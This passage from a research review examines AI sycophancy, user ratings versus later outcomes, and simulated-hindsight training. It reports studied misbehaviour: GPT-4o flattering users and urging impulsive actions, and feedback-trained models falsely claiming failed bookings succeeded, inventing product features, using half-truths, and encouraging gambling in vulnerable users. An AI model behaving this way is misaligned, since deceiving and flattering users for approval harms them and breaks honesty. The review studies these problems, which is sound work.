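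Participants also saw only approval or criticism, because the researchers left out a neutral version after finding that readers often took neutral replies as agreement. The high ratings could therefore reflect a dislike of criticism more than a liking for flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a study in which 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. When asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. That is well above the third expected by chance, but a large minority preferred something else.

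### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

User approval misled OpenAI in April 2025. The company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

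The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the thumbs ratings probably increased the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy then, its other automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI went ahead. Its user trials relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that it had added to the training, so they were poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to please users.

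The problem was clear by the Sunday after the release. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

This is the clearest case of a developer blaming short-term approval for making its assistant worse, but OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It didn't report training the same model without the thumbs ratings, which would have shown how much they contributed. User feedback also helped alert the company after the release. The flattery was obvious enough to notice within days, unlike a missed referral or a bad pension decision. OpenAI's account doesn't cover what happened to people who acted on the model's advice.

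### Do people simply want someone else to decide?

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may also be high because people have a robust desire to defer. Anyone who hires an expert defers to some extent, and a patient who follows a doctor's advice without questioning it isn't necessarily making a mistake. If users knowingly want an assistant to decide for them, their approval may accurately reflect that they got what they wanted.

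The transcripts offer some support for this. Users asked Claude for verdicts and ready-made messages and rarely pushed back, and Anthropic describes them as voluntarily giving up their agency. The study's measure of potential is also consistent with this reading. It counts a conversation as having potential for distorted actions if the user keeps asking what to do, even if every answer is excellent. Some of the high ratings may therefore come from people who wanted good advice and received it.

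People can also have sensible reasons for choosing an agreeable chatbot, such as wanting company after a bad day. In the experiment with 500 people, those who chose the sycophantic chatbot tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed what users wrote about ChatGPT's sycophancy and found that about 10% of discussions were positive. Some users compared the validation to a technique from psychotherapy.

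People who prefer an agreeable model may like it for more than its flattery. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, many users publicly asked for GPT-4o back. In *When AI Gives Advice*, raters with experience giving advice compared answers without knowing their source, and they also preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy.

People can recognise flattery when asked about it. Participants in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) rated highly sycophantic chatbots about 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than restrained ones. But people may not think about flattery when they want advice. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described the flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and that flattery swayed people more when they considered the adviser objective. These participants seem to have believed they were getting an outside opinion, which suggests they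 were not deliberately choosing flattery.

Wanting someone else to decide, as when a patient asks a surgeon to choose the operation, also doesn't mean accepting a wrong decision. Deference therefore explains little of the approval from users who adopted false beliefs. Someone who asks an assistant "am I crazy?" presumably wants to know the answer, even if they hope it is no.

A considered choice to defer better explains the messages and decisions that users asked Claude to take over. The low ratings from users who regretted sending a message are only slight evidence against this explanation, because a considered choice can still turn out badly, as when a patient accepts the risks of an operation and later regrets it. The transcripts show little about how things went for people who sent a message and were content with it. Researchers could learn their view only by asking them again, as some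 studies have done weeks after the conversation.

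## What do studies find when they return to users later?

Researchers have questioned people again days, weeks and in one case a year after they talked to an AI system, with mixed results. A flattering chatbot got better ratings but left people slightly less happy with their social lives. A chatbot for people recovering from a breakup was popular and useful. A large trial of everyday advice found no lasting benefit or harm.

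### Two or three weeks after one conversation

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. In July 2025, 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population, each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. About one in nine discussed a hobby, and the others chose a problem with their health, career or relationships. The researchers varied three things in the advice conversations: how strongly the model's instructions stressed safety, whether it had to suggest concrete steps, and whether it was given the person's background. The combinations made eight advice groups, and the hobby group was the ninth.

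About 95% of participants answered follow-up questions two to three weeks later. In the advice groups, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, whose chatbot had also made suggestions. The share in the advice groups was slightly higher when the model had information about the person's background (77.7%) than when it did not (73.6%). More than 60% followed the advice even when an AI grader rated its consequences as serious, hard to reverse or time-consuming.

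The researchers combined ten questionnaires on topics such as mood, sleep and work into a single well-being score, on which one unit is roughly a standard deviation. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than people who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up, the gap was 0.02, which could easily be chance. The hobby group also talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none.

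The trial found no lasting harm either. About 6% to 8% of people in every group, with or without personal advice, got markedly worse on short tests for depression and anxiety.

However, participants had more protection than ordinary users. A second model filtered every reply before it appeared, and GPT-4o had to replace any reply flagged as harmful. The researchers reviewed the flagged replies and found that 0.09% of all replies contained potentially harmful advice. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one of these harmful replies. The filter may have missed some bad advice, because the professionals whose judgements trained it often disagreed about how harmful an answer was.

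The hobby group also shows how a later rating can mislead. At the follow-up, people who had followed their advice rated it about one point higher, on a five-point scale, for making them feel better than people who hadn't, and their well-being had improved more. These differences appeared both among people who had asked for advice and among those who had talked about hobbies. People who act on suggestions may be more willing to change something in their lives, or to report an improvement. A company that surveyed only people who had asked for advice might miss this and conclude that the advice worked.

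### Weeks of flattery and warmth

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* includes a three-week trial with 1,400 US adults, 1,364 of whom were included in the analysis. The researchers gave people a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or no chatbot at all. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about possibly unwise things they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting their sleep. About 84% of the people with a chatbot completed every session, and 90% of those without one completed both of their surveys.

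After their sessions, users of the sycophantic version felt better and more understood than users of the other two. They also found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice. They felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, even though the chatbot remembered nothing from one session to the next.

Over the same three weeks, they were less satisfied with their real social interactions than users of the neutral version, scoring 5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They also became almost as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family. But they spent no less time with other people and felt no less understood by them, and the three chatbots did not differ in their effect on emotional well-being.

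The researchers suggest that the chatbot made human company seem worse by comparison. Users of the neutral version felt 0.56 points more understood by people than by the chatbot. The gap was only 0.13 points for users of the sycophantic version, and this narrowing statistically accounted for about 41% of the loss of satisfaction. The researchers also tested another explanation, that flattery made people think worse of those they had quarrelled with. They found no such effect after a single conversation in a separate group of 1,099 people.

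This is fairly good evidence that higher ratings can accompany a worse result. But the loss was only a fifth of a point, and the researchers had listed social satisfaction as an exploratory measure. The trial also found that flattery changed how people felt about their relationships, but it doesn't show that anyone lost a friend by following the advice.

Ratings can also change as the novelty wears off. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 so that its replies encouraged a relationship with the user more or less strongly. They asked each of 2,028 UK adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the study.

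In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile, people became sadder about the conversations ending, especially with the warmer versions. Users of the warmer versions also became more interested in having an AI companion in the future, but their emotional and social health was no better.

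Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, like those developers use in training, overestimate how much people will like a warm assistant in the long run. Collecting ratings over several weeks could correct this error but might not reveal bad advice. People never found the warmer versions more helpful than the colder ones, and that comparison stayed stable throughout the month.

In a shorter trial, reported in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from an AI on five consecutive days. Repeated use had a larger effect than personalisation on how competent and useful they found the assistant. Developers who rely on ratings from first conversations may therefore misjudge what regular users think.

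### A year with companion chatbots

Keeping track of users for a year is much harder. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, and invited them to a second survey about 12 months later. Only 439 took part. Almost 60% of the original group were no longer active on Prolific, the recruitment site, so the researchers couldn't contact them.

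Those who returned had lower well-being at the start than those who did not, and had used the chatbots less intensively. To correct for such differences, the researchers used a method devised by the economist James Heckman. It first estimates each person's chance of returning from what they reported in the first survey. It then gives each returning person the number

$$\lambda=\frac{\varphi(z)}{\Phi(z)}$$

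where $\Phi(z)$ is the estimated chance of returning and $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at the same point. Someone with an 80% chance of returning gets 0.35, and someone with a 37% chance gets 1.02. A person who returned against the odds probably had some unmeasured reason to do so, and that reason might also be linked to their well-being. Including $\lambda$ in the main analysis allows for this.

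The correction is more reliable if some factor predicts who returns but is unrelated to their well-being. The best predictor in this study was how many tasks a person had previously completed on Prolific, which is plausibly unrelated to well-being. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that no correction can fully recover what happened to the people who didn't return.

At the second survey, people who used the chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Both links were weak, and together they imply that someone whose use was one standard deviation higher would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower through less time with others in person. The researchers measured all three in the same survey, so unhappy or isolated people may instead have turned to chatbots more. Use at the start of the study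 did not directly predict well-being a year later.

A randomised trial avoids the problem that people who choose to use a chatbot may differ from those who don't. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. They found no overall effect on social health or relationships, though a trial this small could miss an effect as weak as the one in the Character.AI study.

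Both studies are mainly about companionship rather than advice. Only about 7% of people who still used Character.AI after a year described their chatbots as advisers who helped them reflect.

### Trials that found a benefit

*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) tested a chatbot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 254 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom. In one session of about 20 minutes, the chatbot looked for a painful belief about the breakup, such as "I'm not good enough", and helped the user question it. The control group only filled in surveys.

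After a week, distress had fallen by 9.2 points among those who used the chatbot and 3.7 points in the control group. After about five weeks, it had fallen by 9.8 and 7.3 points. The benefit lasted, but the difference between the groups more than halved because the control group kept recovering. The chatbot may have sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway.

People also liked the chatbot, giving it 7.9 out of 10 when asked immediately after the session whether they would recommend it. The control group gave its survey app 5.8. Some people found the chatbot's directness uncomfortable and others valued it, so an assistant can challenge its users and still earn good ratings.

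The trial's results probably overstate the effect of the chatbot's method. A third of participants did not complete the one-week survey, and the researchers sent the later survey only to people who had finished the first day's tasks. The control group had no conversation, so any sympathetic chatbot might have helped as much.

Early improvements often fade. Menzel and colleagues cite a study of 12 single-session digital tools for depression. Nearly all helped immediately, but only two still showed a benefit after four weeks.

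Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, found smaller gains over a longer period. They studied 486 US students and gave some of them Flourish, an app whose chatbot suggests activities such as keeping a journal or complimenting someone. After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive feelings and less loneliness than students on a waiting list, but their depression and anxiety did not differ significantly. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app and a third owns shares in it, so an independent trial would be more convincing.

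### A loss that owners could not see

Profits offer a test of advice that doesn't depend on how people feel about it. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses either a GPT-4-based adviser on WhatsApp or a standard business guide (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*). Over the next two months, the researchers asked them four times about their revenue and profits, and 97% answered every time.

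On average, the AI adviser had no detectable effect. But among owners whose businesses had been performing below the median, those with the adviser did nearly 10% worse than those with the guide. Among the stronger businesses, owners with the adviser did about 15% better, though the evidence for this gain is weaker.

Otis and colleagues first thought that weaker owners had asked about harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, instead attributes the difference to which suggestions owners chose to follow from the several that the adviser usually offered at once. An appendix contrasts a generic suggestion to cut prices, which could reduce profits, with a specific one to rent out new gaming accessories, which could raise them.

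The weaker owners could not know what they would have earned with the guide. Small firms' profits vary so much that few owners could have traced a 10% loss to the adviser. The researchers found the loss only by comparing groups.

### How early ratings compare with later outcomes

The table compares six of these studies. Retention is the share of participants who completed the follow-up or the full study, unless otherwise noted.

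| Study | Design | Last measurement | Retention | Immediate response | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Randomised: advice or hobby chat | 2–3 weeks after the chat | About 95% | Well-being slightly lower after advice | No difference in well-being |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | Randomised: three chatbot styles or none | End of 3 weeks of use | 84% with a chatbot, 90% without | Flattering version more helpful and understanding | Slightly lower social satisfaction than with neutral version |
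| Kirk and colleagues | Randomised: warmer or colder chatbot | End of 4 weeks of use | 89% | Warmer versions more engaging but no more helpful | Smaller lead in appeal, more attachment, no health benefit |
| Zhang and colleagues | Observational: two surveys | About 12 months | 37% | None reported | Heavier current use went with lower well-being |
| Menzel and colleagues | Randomised: breakup chatbot or surveys only | About 5 weeks | 67% at one week; 173 of 254 people at 5 weeks | Chatbot users more likely to recommend it | Less distress, though the gap narrowed |
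| Otis and colleagues | Randomised: AI adviser or business guide | About 2 months | 97% | None reported | No average effect; weaker businesses did worse |

Ratings and outcomes diverged most clearly in the trial of flattery. They diverged partly in Kirk's trial, where the more appealing chatbots neither improved health nor measurably damaged it. Ratings and outcomes agreed in the breakup trial. In the UK advice trial, the immediate dip in well-being made the advice look slightly worse than it turned out to be. The Character.AI and Kenyan studies don't report ratings of the conversations, so they can't show whether people approved of something that later harmed them.

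This is too little evidence to say how often ratings mislead, but the assistant's style seems to matter. Ratings and later outcomes diverged most clearly for a chatbot that the researchers had told to agree with people, and matched most clearly for one they had designed to question people's beliefs. Most of these trials also used older models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and newer assistants may behave differently.

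### Harms that none of these studies could detect

Even the UK advice trial could easily have missed a harm that affected few people. Only about 240 members of the hobby group completed the follow-up. Suppose 7% of them had become markedly more depressed or anxious, compared with 9% of those who received advice. The advice would then have harmed one extra person in 50, but the difference would have looked like chance because the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points. A much smaller risk would matter with hundreds of millions of users.

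Most of the studies also ended too soon to detect harms like those to the man with low iron and the woman who cashed in her pension, which took months to appear. The Character.AI study lasted long enough, but it did not record what advice people had received or what happened as a result.

Waiting longer also wouldn't reveal a harm that people never recognise, such as a needless scan. Apart from the Kenyan experiment, these studies relied mainly on people's accounts of how they felt, and even the Kenyan owners reported their own profits.

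Researchers could look for missed illnesses by giving some patients an AI adviser and comparing their medical records with other patients' a year later. They would have to recruit people with the same symptom, because a general sample of 2,000 adults might include only a few with, for example, unexplained low iron.

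## Does showing raters simulated outcomes fix the problem?

Following people for months is slow, and many drop out. Liang and colleagues proposed a faster method called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS). An AI model simulates what happens after the conversation, and the rater sees the result before judging the advice. The method worked well for shopping advice, where buyers find out on delivery whether the advice was right. Medical and financial advice is harder, because the simulation can't include harms that the model hasn't learned about.

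### How the method works

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. The method has five steps:

1. The shopper asks the assistant which of three televisions to buy.
2. After reading the answer, the shopper chooses one or leaves without buying.
3. A world model, meaning a model that predicts the consequences of actions, simulates the outcome. The television might arrive and turn out to have only 4K resolution.
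4. The rater sees this outcome and then judges the assistant's service.
5. The developer trains the assistant on these judgements in the usual way.

With interaction-time feedback, the rater doesn't see the simulated outcome. The rater can be a person or another model. In the main training experiments, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B served as the shopper, the world model and the rater.

Liang and colleagues tried two versions. With partial hindsight, the rater gets limited information, such as whether the chosen product meets the shopper's requirement, which is about as much as a real customer would learn. With oracle hindsight, the rater gets the full set of facts.

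### Why raising false hopes stops paying

People who rate advice straight after a conversation rate its foresight value, which depends on beliefs that the answer itself has shaped. With simulated hindsight, the rating should instead follow

$$H=\mathbb{E}_{w}[U\mid a]$$

where $U$ is the user's true utility, $a$ is what the user decides to do, and $w$ stands for the world model's beliefs about the facts. An answer can change $a$. It can't change $w$ as long as the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

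An assistant could falsely tell the woman who asked about cashing in her pension that no penalty applies. If the world model is given that claim, it might simulate a future without a penalty. If it is given only the fact that she cashed in the pension, the simulation will include the penalty whatever the assistant told her, so the false claim won't improve the assistant's rating.

Showing raters simulated outcomes can work even if the world model is imperfect, because the model's mistakes don't depend on the assistant's answer. The assistant therefore can't gain by causing them.

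But training can still exploit mistakes that were in the world model from the start. If the world model has never learned about the penalty for cashing in a pension, doing so looks good in every simulated future, and training will favour recommending it. The rater has also read the conversation, so a warm tone may still raise the rating a little.

### The training experiments

Liang and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to give advice in a simulated shop, a restaurant guide and a course catalogue. Users chose among three options, each with a price and eight features. The assistant could see the list of features, with some entries left blank, but users had to ask about the features. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each setting.

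In the shop, a customer's true utility was 0 if they bought nothing and −1 if their purchase lacked the required feature. Otherwise, it was the price of the cheapest product with that feature divided by the price paid. For example, a customer who needed an 8K television and paid $1,860 for one when the cheapest cost $1,438 had a true utility of about 0.77.

The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B in the shop, with satisfaction ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

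| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

As training on immediate feedback continued, satisfaction rose and true utility fell, until customers did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. Training on partial hindsight raised both. The much smaller world model simulated outcomes less accurately but kept most of the benefit, which supports the argument that the simulator need not be perfect. For restaurant and course advice, immediate feedback also raised immediate satisfaction and lowered true utility, while hindsight raised true utility.

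Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used the same shop in a follow-up, *Machine Bullshit*, to examine how the advice became worse. They controlled whether the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, and counted how often Llama-3-8B claimed that it did. When the model wasn't told whether the product had the feature, the rate of such claims rose from 20.9% before training on immediate satisfaction to 84.5% afterwards. When the product lacked the feature, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

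The researchers also asked the model multiple-choice questions to estimate its beliefs. They concluded that it had mainly stopped reporting the truth, and it did not seem to have become confused about the facts. Better product knowledge would therefore not have corrected the advice.

Half-truths, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its risks, also became more harmful. They were associated with a drop of 0.49 in the customer's utility before training and 0.89 afterwards. Half-truths are harder to catch than lies because every fact the customer checks turns out to be correct.

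### The test with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online. Each talked to a version of Llama-3-8B, trained on either immediate feedback or partial hindsight, in one of ten shopping scenarios. Participants chose their questions from a short menu, and the researchers had generated the answers in advance. Participants then decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers next learned whether the product met their requirement, while non-buyers got no new information. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

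| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants' immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that looked only at them would have had no reason to prefer the more honest assistant. These ratings correlated significantly with true utility among users of the more honest assistant, as we would expect if its answers gave people accurate expectations, but not among users of the assistant trained on immediate feedback.

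This is good evidence that hindsight can correct inflated expectations in a simple purchase. But the sessions took about five minutes, and nobody spent their own money. Participants saw the product's actual features before giving their second rating, so the study tested an assistant trained with simulated outcomes, but not whether people would believe a simulation. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B are also small models from 2023 and 2024. Current assistants get much more honesty training and may invent product features less readily.

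Simulated customers may also exaggerate how much people like false promises. *Machine Bullshit* reports that after training on immediate satisfaction, more than 80% of the assistant's answers got a perfect five from the evaluator. Human participants were much less enthusiastic, giving an average rating of 3.74.

### Earlier experiments on optimising for user feedback

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) had already studied what happens when training rewards whatever wins approval. People had between three and ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers to programming problems and questions about long stories were correct. After RLHF, the model was better at convincing them that it was right but no better at the tasks.

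This result is weaker than it first appeared. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it had cut most of the stories very short. In roughly 86% to 88% of the examples, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When they repeated one of the simulated experiments with full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the tests with people. They still accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the original experiments show how strongly this incentive affects ordinary RLHF.

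Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket, and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the assistant instead learned to talk users out of booking.

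In another setting, modelled on therapy, the assistant learned to encourage habits such as gambling in users who would reward it for doing so. This happened even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, and the assistant continued to behave well with the others. Such a pattern could easily go unnoticed in an average rating or a small sample of conversations.

One of these experiments shows how simulated hindsight can fail. Users asked whether they should try something risky, such as smoking or gambling for the first time. They then learned the simulated outcome and rated the rest of the conversation. The researchers had written the simulation so that people who took the risk enjoyed it. The assistant learned to leave out the dangers, because users who went ahead gave better ratings.

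Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this aftermath was unrealistic. It shows that raters can see an outcome before judging the advice and still reward the harmful answer when the simulated future includes the first cigarette but leaves out the disease.

### Can a simulator judge a credence good?

The features of a television are easy to check, so the shopping experiments mostly concerned an experience good. But one failure resembled the problem of credence goods. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. One suitable model cost $950 and another cost $770. The assistant trained on partial hindsight claimed that only the $950 model was suitable, and the customer bought it.

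The dishwasher had adjustable racks, so the outcome gave the customer no reason to complain, just like the driver who pays for an unnecessary new cooler and leaves with a working car. Partial hindsight can show customers that a service was insufficient, but it gives them little evidence about whether a cheaper one would have been enough.

A simulation could in principle do better than real life, because it can run the same person's future under two different choices. A rater could see that the patient would have been equally healthy without the scan, or that the $770 dishwasher would have met the customer's needs. Real patients and customers see only the outcome of the choice they made. Oracle hindsight uses this advantage in the shop, where the researchers have a complete list of products and features. No such list exists for medical advice, so the comparison depends on how accurate the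 world model is.

If the world model underestimates a risk, raters who see its simulated outcomes can still prefer the worse advice. In the earlier example of the man with low iron, reassurance seemed worth 0.8 to him and a referral 0.5, but reassurance carried a 5% risk of a later loss of 20. If the world model puts that risk at 1%, a rater who takes its forecasts into account values reassurance at $0.8-0.01\times20=0.6$, which is still more than the referral's 0.5. With the same sensitivity and penalty as before, the trained assistant reassures about 73% of such men.

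Even a perfect world model can fail if each rater sees only one simulated future. Reassurance turns out well in 95% of the futures, and raters who see one of those prefer it about 64.6% of the time. In the other 5% they see the late diagnosis and almost always prefer the referral. Overall, reassurance wins about

$$0.95\times0.646+0.05\times0\approx0.61$$

of the comparisons. Since comparisons ignore the strength of a preference, one terrible outcome counts no more than one slight preference. The trained assistant would reassure about 91% of the men, hardly fewer than the 95% it would reassure without any hindsight. Of the 50 who are ill in every 1,000, about 45 would find out late.

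Developers could avoid this by showing raters a summary of many simulated outcomes, such as "five in a hundred men who took this advice had a serious illness that doctors found late". The shopping experiments did not have this problem because whether a television has 8K resolution is not a matter of chance.

A doctor or a well-informed AI judge could give the rater a similar summary of risks without any simulation. *Future-as-Label* (2026), which trains models to forecast events, draws a related distinction between real outcomes, which add new evidence, and a model's judgments of predictions, which re-evaluate available information and can pass on the model's biases. Simulated hindsight can remind raters of an overlooked risk that is already represented in the world model, but it can't reveal a previously unknown harm, such as liver damage from a new drug.

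A preregistered test in *Augur* (2026) suggests that a simulation may add little to the information a language model already has. Augur simulates how people react to changes in products and policies. The researchers had four language models classify 50 decisions, either from the title alone or from the title and a simulation of people's reactions. Overall, the simulation did not meet the criteria they had set in advance, which included an average gain of at least six percentage points. It helped most when the title gave the least information. Although the task wasn't personal advice, the result leaves open whether raters need a simulated story or only the relevant facts.

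Language models may also make simulated lives too pleasant. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) warns that assistants tend to be positive and subservient in ways people normally aren't, which makes them less accurate at simulating people. A simulated sister might forgive a cruel message more quickly than a real sister would. Keeping the conversation out of the world model's prompt would not remove this bias, because the bias would be the same whatever the assistant wrote.

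For some advice, the difficulty is deciding what counts as a good outcome, and a simulator doesn't settle that. The shopping experiments used a formula based on price and features to judge outcomes, but for the student who quarrelled with his sister, someone has to decide how to weigh his relief this month against a lost relationship in two years. Denton and colleagues argue that developers who train for long-term effects must state whose welfare they are pursuing, over what period and by which values.

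### How far ahead does the simulation have to look?

A simulation has to stop somewhere, and later harms then drop out of the rating again. Liang and colleagues derived a limit on the resulting error. If raters compare two assistants by what happens up to step $N$, the estimated difference in utility can be wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the best and worst possible values of a single step. Over an unlimited future, the range of possible value is $(r_{\max}-r_{\min})/(1-\gamma)$, so the unseen share of that range is $\gamma^{N+1}$.

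Suppose each step is a week and $\gamma$ is 0.99, so that a loss a year from now counts about 59% as much as a loss today. For a more patient person, with a weekly factor of 0.999, it would count about 95% as much. The table shows the share that the simulation leaves out.

| Length of simulation | Unseen share, weekly factor 0.99 | Unseen share, weekly factor 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 96% | Over 99% |
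| 1 year | 59% | 95% |
| 5 years | 7% | 77% |

These are worst cases. Three weeks may reveal almost everything about a product that either works on arrival or doesn't. Pension advice is closer to the worst case, because most of its effects come years later and savers have good reason to be patient.

A short simulation could make the problem worse. If raters saw only the first three weeks after the man with low iron took the assistant's advice, they would see the tablets working and might trust the reassurance more.

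Developers can run a simulation for longer, which takes more computing time, but the formula covers only what happens after the simulation ends. It assumes that the simulation itself is accurate, and small errors in a simulated life can build up. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a world model may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

Longer simulations are becoming available. *E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 days of everyday life, in which actions could have delayed results and people's circumstances changed. Its evaluator judged more of the storylines meaningful than with four simpler methods, and the simulated people repeated themselves less. But meaningful storylines aren't necessarily accurate forecasts, and 60 days would still be too short for the man with low iron.

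### Later versions of the idea

No independent team appears to have repeated the original shopping experiments, but several have trained assistants on other kinds of simulated futures. Most of these simulations stop when the conversation ends. *CollabLLM* (2025), for example, scores an answer by simulating the turns that might follow it. This can reward an answer that helps later in the conversation, but the simulation doesn't cover harms that appear months afterwards.

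The quality of the simulated user matters. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) compared training on simulated conversations with training on single answers in real conversations. Only training with the simulator that behaved enough like a human consistently matched or improved on the single-answer method.

The closest test against real behaviour comes from Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) took the openings of 1,500 real conversations and had a simulated user continue each one with different versions of the assistant. A separate model then predicted from each finished conversation whether the user would come back.

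They checked these predictions against 16 live experiments. In comparisons where the simulated and live results both showed a significant change, the direction matched 86% of the time. This is encouraging, but the predictions were about whether people returned, which the company can observe within days. The result doesn't show that a simulator can predict a missed illness or a broken friendship.

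Promising simulated results can also be misleading. When Zhu and colleagues selected answers that made users more likely to agree with the assistant, predicted retention rose by about one percentage point and signs of distress fell, but users also wrote shorter messages. The researchers concluded that users were revealing less of their distress rather than feeling better. A developer who had simulated only retention and distress might have considered the change a success.

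The company's released version balanced 26 signals, including whether users gained an insight or complained. In a live test, it brought more people back and increased the behaviours that the researchers consider signs of therapeutic progress. The researchers did not measure changes in depression directly, because questionnaires burden users and many stop answering. They argue that people have to return before they can benefit, and that people who used Ash more have had greater improvement in symptoms. But people who are already improving may be more likely to keep using it.

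Zhu and colleagues use their simulator to screen out bad versions of an assistant, then check the remaining candidate with real users. They don't assume the simulator will stay accurate when an assistant behaves in new ways.

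## Could real outcomes be collected and used in training?

A developer could wait and see what happens to real people instead of simulating the future. It would choose a type of advice, randomly assign users to different versions of the assistant, and find out months later how they were doing. It would then compare the groups and use the difference to decide which version to release or what to reward in training. Companies and health services already do parts of this, mostly in medicine. But serious harms are rare, so the groups have to be very large, and the model may be obsolete by the time the results arrive.

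### Choosing which advice to follow up

Advice is easiest to follow up when someone already records the outcomes, such as diagnoses, tax penalties or missed loan payments. Nobody keeps such records of damaged relationships, so a developer would have to ask the student who quarrelled with his sister how things turned out.

It also helps if harm is fairly common among the people who ask, as it is among men with unexplained low iron. A study of a few thousand such men would reveal more about missed referrals than one of the same number of ordinary users.

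### Assigning versions at random

Google ran a study of this kind from June 2025 to April 2026. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers randomly assigned users of the Fitbit health app to discuss their symptoms with one of five versions of an assistant. One version let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do, while the other four asked for more information. Users could report a doctor's diagnosis straight away, and those who hadn't yet seen a doctor got a reminder two weeks later. The versions that asked questions had the doctor's diagnosis among their top five suggestions 72% to 78% of the time, significantly more often than the one that let users lead.

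Random assignment matters because people who choose a particular assistant may already differ from those who don't. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collected what 26 experts had learned from testing changes to online services. In one of their examples, a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, methods that estimated the long-term effect without using the random assignment were often biased, and some got the direction of the effect wrong.

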